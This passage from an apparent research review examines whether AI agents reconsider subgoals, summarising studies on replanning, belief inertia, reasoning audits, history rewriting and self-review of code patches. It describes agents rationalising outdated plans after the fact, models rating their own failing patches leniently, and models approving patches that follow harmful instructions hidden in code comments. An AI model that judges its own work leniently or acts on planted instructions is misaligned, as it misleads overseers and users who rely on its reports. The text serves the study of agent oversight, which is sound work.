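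The replanning prompt comes close to asking whether a subgoal is still worth pursuing. The agent must say whether the original plan is salvageable, then either continue from the last successful step or start over. But the output format puts the yes or no before the reasoning. GPT-5 nano can reason privately before it writes anything, so the format doesn't prove that it decided before reasoning, but the written explanation comes too late to affect the decision. Aghzal and colleagues don't report how often the agent gave up its plan, or whether it was right to.

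They report that the new plans were less similar to plans written by people, whether the agent wrote its subgoals in ordinary language or in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems.

| Share of steps in the human plan | Ordinary language, before | After | PDDL, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matched exactly by one step | 60.6% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Missing from the agent's plan | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 14.5% |

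Yet the agents completed more subgoals and more tasks after replanning, which Aghzal and colleagues attribute to what the agents had learned by exploring the site. So closeness to a human plan is a poor measure of whether replanning worked. The comparison may also be unfair, because agents that keep their plan are instructed to list only the remaining steps, so the new plan would omit any they had already completed.

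The gain in success may have come from the extra time that replanning gave the agent on the task. Aghzal and colleagues didn't compare replanning with letting the agent continue under its old plan. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little. The judge was also GPT-5 nano, and its judgments matched the researchers' on 43 of 50 final results and 41 of 50 subgoals.

The agent replans only after a subgoal has failed, which limits what the result shows about subgoals that no longer serve a purpose. In the chart-script example, the repair is going well, so nothing would trigger a new plan.

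### Repeating an action and keeping a plan

Web agents often repeat themselves. In Aghzal and colleagues' runs with GPT-5 nano, 34.2% of all actions changed nothing on the page, and in 10.4% of failures the agent had taken the same action more than three times. In one task, the agent tried to select a theme park from a menu on the operator's website, failed, clicked on the menu, and repeated these steps twice more.

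Selecting the park was a sensible aim, and the agent may not have known another way to do it. Even when it received a plan written by people, it completed only 36.4% of tasks. Repeated clicks can come from an agent that can't carry out a good plan or from one that refuses to give up a bad one, so someone reading that log could mistake inability for attachment to the subgoal.

An agent's failure to recover from a wrong turn is just as ambiguous. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), which tests agents with a very large number of tools, finds that they often make some progress, then drift off any path that could lead to a solution and don't return. In many of these cases the agent had already retrieved a tool that would have helped. The paper attributes this to a failure to select the right tool, which could mean that the agent stuck to its course or that it didn't recognize the tool as useful.

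Keeping a plan is also often the right choice. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) cites experiments in which agents had to adjust travel itineraries after something went wrong. Repairing the plan preserved 86% to 92% of the itinerary, while replanning from scratch preserved 57% to 65%. One form of repair did at least as well as full replanning in all but one condition, in which the strongest model replanned after several disruptions at once.

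The same point applies when an agent replans constantly. In *ReHoPER* (2026), a model solves a problem through a series of smaller questions and makes a new plan after each answer. The paper found that the new plan often changed the next question, but less often on a task the model could work through word by word. It attributes this difference to the model finding a useful order and keeping to it. That is probably right, but a model that had stopped considering alternatives would produce the same result.

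A reader can tell reconsideration from rationalization only if the right plan changed at some point in the log. The maths problems and household tasks stayed the same throughout, so their logs have no such point. In the chart-script example, the right plan changes when the client's message arrives. If that happens on turn 20 of 40, the agent's first 19 re-justifications are correct whether or not it checked anything, and only the later ones can show whether it would drop the repair.

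## Procedures meant to make the check depend on the facts

Researchers have tried to improve how agents check themselves by changing their training, what they write before acting, what they can see of their past, and who does the checking. None of the trials below measured whether an agent drops a subgoal that has lost its purpose. Most measured task success, the accuracy of single choices, or the quality of reasoning and ratings. Their results are relevant to the chart-script example only for individual steps the agent would have to take there, such as registering the client's message.

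### Noticing that something has changed

An agent can read a new fact and carry on as if it hadn't. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studied this mainly in ALFWorld, a household simulation. In the paper's example, an agent sees a knife on a table, writes that it still needs to find a knife and goes to search for one.

They collected 100 cases like this from trained agents and measured what the model held to be true about the fact it had neglected. To do so, they added a yes-or-no question to the history, such as "Is the key currently in the box?", and calculated

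belief = (score for "yes" − score for "no") − (the same difference when the model sees the question without any history)

The subtraction removes any general tendency to answer yes to that question. Wang and colleagues then reversed the sign wherever the true answer was no, so that a positive number meant a correct belief. Before the agent's previous action, the belief was close to zero. After the action, but before the agent saw the result, it was strongly wrong. Seeing the result changed it only slightly, and it stayed wrong. They call this belief inertia. When they added a true description of the situation to the history, the belief became correct and the agents solved more of the tasks.

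These cases were chosen because the agent's reasoning had ignored the new information, so wrong beliefs were to be expected. The timing of those beliefs is more informative, because the agent seems to assume an outcome as soon as it acts and then to give the real outcome too little weight. An agent that has just told a client "the charts are on their way" might similarly assume that the client is pleased and overlook the client's reply.

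Estimate-Verify-Update has the agent write what it expected its last action to do, compare that with what happened, and rewrite a short summary of the situation. The summary replaces the full history. Adding these instructions to ReAct prompts for DeepSeek V3.2 raised task success by 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points on six test sets. Training small models to work this way raised task success by 10.4 points on average.

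The gain doesn't seem to come from extra reflection. When Wang and colleagues instead prompted the agent to reflect several times on whether it had made a mistake, it used more reasoning tokens and solved 46.3% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 49.8% for their method. Plain ReAct solved 47.6% on apparently the same test set, so the repeated reflection probably didn't help. They also report that their method beat ReflAct, which has the agent reflect on the task goal.

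According to the formula, the model writes its expectation with the new observation already in its context, so it can adjust the expectation to fit. This weakens the idea that the agent is testing a prediction. A scaffold could avoid the problem by asking for the expectation before it carries out the action. Part of the gain may also come from the shorter history, since cutting old text alone helped small models in the experiments on copying.

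If the agent predicts only the results of the repair, its predictions won't reveal a change in what the client wants, because the client's message isn't one of those results and the repair can still go as expected. To catch the change, the agent would need to record, when it starts the repair, its assumption that the client wants charts, and then compare each new message with that assumption.

### Training an agent to compare actions

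Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, trained models to choose between two possible next actions, one from a successful expert run and one the untrained model had proposed in the same situation. The model saw them in random order, wrote its reasoning and picked one. The reasoning was not scored. The model received a full point for the expert's action, a tenth of a point for any other valid action, and a penalty for leaving out the required format.

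This training came before ordinary imitation of expert runs, and reinforcement learning could be added afterward. The training raised scores by an average of four to six points across three simulated environments and two models. When Liu and colleagues kept the comparison but told the model to choose without reasoning, the final agent did worse in all three environments, so the gain seems to have come partly from reasoning about the two options.

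In a later test, Qwen3-8B chose between actions in 400 new pairs from ALFWorld. In one condition, it was given a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action, presented as if it had written the argument itself, and could give only its final choice.

| Condition | Original model | After comparison training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own reasoning: chose the expert's action | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| No reasoning: chose the expert's action | 46.25% | 80.75% |
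| Planted argument: chose the expert's action | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Planted argument: chose the action it favoured | 81.75% | 28.25% |

The original model followed the planted argument almost as readily as it followed transplanted reasoning in the file-lock experiments. After training, it resisted much more often. By then, though, it could pick the right action 80.75% of the time without writing anything first, so it may have resisted because it had learned which actions work in ALFWorld, much as GPT-4o kept to what it had learned about climate change. The training may not have made the model any better at examining an argument.

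This test doesn't measure how willing an agent is to drop a subgoal, because the situation stayed the same and only the text changed. Resistance to false arguments would help an agent whose context is full of its own outdated justifications. The same resistance could also make the agent ignore a good argument for stopping, and Liu and colleagues didn't plant any good arguments.

They also describe a model trained only by imitation that tried to put a cloth in a cabinet more than 30 times, although the environment kept returning "Nothing happens". A model with the full training made a similar mistake with a spoon, then worked out that it was still at the sink and had to go to the table first. It changed its action and rightly kept its subgoal.

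### Auditing the reasoning before acting

A scaffold could also check the written reasoning and block action on it until it passes. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a procedure, SAVeR, and tests it on questions that a model answers from evidence. The model writes four lines of reasoning in different styles, such as one that starts from assumptions and one that starts from evidence. SAVeR picks two that differ in structure and audits them step by step for six kinds of fault, including circular reasoning and unjustified inference. The model then rewrites only the faulty steps, and SAVeR repeats the audit, up to ten times.

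In one case, the model had to give the seating capacity of an arena. It guessed a range of 3,500 to 4,000 and settled on 3,700. The audit flagged the guess, and the repaired reasoning used the exact number from a source.

With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, the audit found no fault in 81.36% of SAVeR's reasoning, compared with 24.89% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The share of answers that were exactly right rose much less, from 38.3% to 43.7%. When Yuan and colleagues removed the repair step, the share of reasoning without faults fell to 33.68%, but 44.0% of the answers were still right. On a second set of questions, the repairs again led to far fewer faults in the reasoning but about the same accuracy.

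That is what one would expect if the model were adjusting its reasons to fit an answer it had already reached, although the totals would be the same if the repairs fixed some answers and spoiled others. The fault counts also favor SAVeR, because SAVeR tries to satisfy the same audit that scores the reasoning. Yuan and colleagues call reasoning "faithful" when the available evidence supports each step, so reasoning can be faithful in their sense without having caused the answer.

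An audit like this would catch an agent that wrote "The client is waiting for the charts", because the inbox contradicts that claim. The audit might well pass "Charts make a report clearer", which is true but irrelevant. None of the six faults clearly covers evidence that the agent leaves out of its reasoning.

### Rewriting the agent's history

An agent's old justifications can influence its later decisions, so a designer might want to delete or correct them. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. In its first experiment, an agent fills in a plan, such as a week of meals and venues, by looking up values with tools and storing them. The researchers froze 319 runs after the agent had stored a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue each run with four different histories,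 leaving the stored value wrong in all four. The score is the share of the next two or three entries needing work that were right when the run ended.

| What the history contained | Entries right at the end |
| --- | --- |
| The original record, with the mistake | 50.1% |
| The mistake rewritten as if the agent had stored the right value | 43.7% |
| The original record and a note with no information | 50.6% |
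| The original record and a truthful note giving the mistake and the right value | 65.8% |

The rewritten history also contained the right value, but the models did worse with it than with the original. One explanation is that they treated the entry as finished and didn't go back to it. That can't fully explain the drop, because the rewriting also lowered their scores on entries it didn't mention.

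Most of the gain from the truthful note came at the entry it named, and the gain depended on someone knowing the right value. In a separate run, a note that pointed out the mistake without giving the right value had no clear effect. If that carries over, telling an agent "the client now wants a table" would help it more than telling it "your plan may be out of date".

The second experiment used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped an agent just after it had changed a database, then varied whether the change had really happened and whether the history reported it.

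| | The change had not happened | The change had happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **History reports success** | 28.5% of tasks completed | 48.9% |
| **History reports failure** | 45.4% | 38.5% |

The models did better with the true report in both columns. When the history falsely reported failure, Claude Sonnet 5 often made the change a second time. In tasks where the change had added a record, it created a duplicate in about half of its runs. Part of the effect may come from a difference in wording, since only the failure message stated outright whether any data had changed.

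These experiments measured recovery and task success, and none of the edits only removed an agent's reasons. They support keeping the record of actions accurate, but they don't show whether deleting justifications helps. In the chart-script example, a scaffold could delete the paragraphs about why the repair matters, but it should keep the fact that the script is half edited, or the agent might later run it without knowing. Wiping the memory of Reflexion agents didn't carry this risk, because each new attempt at a household task started afresh.

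### Who judges the work

Coding agents often write a change and then review it themselves. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this makes the review more lenient. They had models write patches for real software bugs and rate how correct each patch was, then ran the project's tests to see which patches worked. Depending on the condition, the model rated its patch in the same response, in its next turn, or in a new conversation where the patch appeared in a user's message.

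In the new conversation, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. The extra leniency went mostly to failing patches. Khullar and colleagues also tested patches that followed harmful instructions they had hidden in code comments. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve these patches when the patches appeared as the model's own work.

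When a model rated a patch in a new conversation, telling it that it or another model had written the patch typically moved the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. When the patch placed in the model's own turn came from a different model, the leniency often disappeared, though models still underrated the risk of some computer-use actions they hadn't generated. Larger reasoning budgets made no consistent difference.

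Labels had a different effect in the latitude experiment, where Gemma 3 12B stopped favouring its first answer when the prompt attributed that answer to another model. The studies that Pakhomov and colleagues cite are also mixed. In two of them, older models caught errors more often when the errors appeared to be the user's, and in another, authorship made no difference. Moving the review to a new conversation is therefore probably more reliable than relabelling the work.

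Khullar and colleagues tested ratings of single actions and warn that they didn't study long tasks. Judging whether a patch is correct also differs from judging whether anyone still needs it. But an agent that re-justifies its subgoal is in the same position that led to lenient ratings, since it judges its own work right after the text in which it did that work.

A fresh reviewer would need the client's messages. If the agent summarizes them, it can leave out the one that matters, so the scaffold should copy them word for word. Having a fresh reviewer read them takes more compute than asking a follow-up question, which can reuse the model's earlier processing of the conversation. Developers should also test any reviewer on the agent's own live work, because a reviewer that performs well on a fixed set of examples from elsewhere may still be lenient in use.

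### Three ways to ask about the chart script

The findings can inform how a scaffold words its check. The three prompts below are this reference's own, written for the moment after the client has said that a table will do. In the simplest, the agent has to justify its subgoal:

> Your current subgoal is to repair the export script. Explain why it still serves the client's goal, then give your next action.

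The argument for this wording is that it keeps an agent on its plan, which helped the small model in SGG-ReflAct. The trials gave no evidence that it makes an agent more willing to stop. The wording also assumes the answer, and the agent gets the question in the same conversation in which it does the work.

The agent could instead argue both sides:

> Your current subgoal is to repair the export script. Make the best case for continuing and the best case for dropping it, quoting the client's latest message. Then decide, and give your next action.

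This removes the presupposition and brings the new fact into the text, where a small model is more likely to act on it. But comparing options isn't enough by itself. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the untrained model chose between two actions no better with reasoning (45.00%) than without it (46.25%). If they built the test pairs like the training pairs, the worse action was the model's own proposal, and reasoning about both actions didn't lead it away from that proposal. After training, reasoning raised its score by 5.75 points. Models also tend to overreact to contradiction, so an agent that has just written a strong case for dropping a subgoal might drop a good one.

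The last wording hides the subgoal and has the agent work forward from the goal:

> The client needs a report by 5 p.m., and it is now 3:40. Below are all of the client's messages and the current state of the files. What is the best next step?

Indirect evidence favours this procedure most. Models changed their minds more often when they couldn't see their earlier answer, reasoning afresh worked better than using old notes when facts had changed, and reviewers were stricter in a new conversation. The scaffold would then compare the agent's answer with the subgoal it was pursuing, and treat a mismatch as a reason to reconsider the subgoal. It shouldn't switch subgoals automatically, because hiding the earlier answer also made Gemma 3 12B give in too easily to bad advice.

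Hiding the subgoal has two drawbacks. For the reasons that came out of the AppWorld experiment, the files have to show that the script is half repaired, and a model can probably guess the subgoal from that. An agent that starts from the goal on every turn may also switch between plans that are about equally good and finish none of them. The prompt should therefore include the time each option would still take. An agent can legitimately finish a repair because it needs only ten more minutes, but not because it has already taken two hours.

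There seems to be no published trial of any of these wordings on a subgoal that has lost its purpose. A trial measuring update sensitivity for each prompt, and for an agent with no prompt, would take only 800 runs, 100 for each combination of prompt and client message.

### Is the text worth having as a record?

A designer could still want re-justifications even if they are often post hoc, because other people can check them. If an agent falsely writes "The client is waiting for the charts", a supervisor can discover this by opening the inbox, whether or not the claim influenced the decision. In the arena example, an audit caught an invented number this way.

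A record is weak evidence if the agent would have produced it whether or not its subgoal still served its goal. This is why the invented agent's favourable justifications barely raised the supervisor's confidence.

The reply is right that a supervisor should give little weight to the verdict "this still serves the goal". The defence is also right that the supervisor can learn something by checking the facts cited in support of it. But checking won't always expose a pointless repair, because an agent can defend one without making a false claim, as with "Charts make a report clearer".

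A required format would make omissions easier to see. The scaffold could require each re-justification to quote the client's most recent message about the report and give the time it arrived, so that a reader or a simple program could spot a missing or outdated quotation. For a message as plain as "a table will do", however, the scaffold itself could copy the text into the log. The agent's own selection is most useful when the relevant fact is buried in a long email, but that is also when the agent is most likely to miss the fact and when a reader who relies on the record won't notice the omission.
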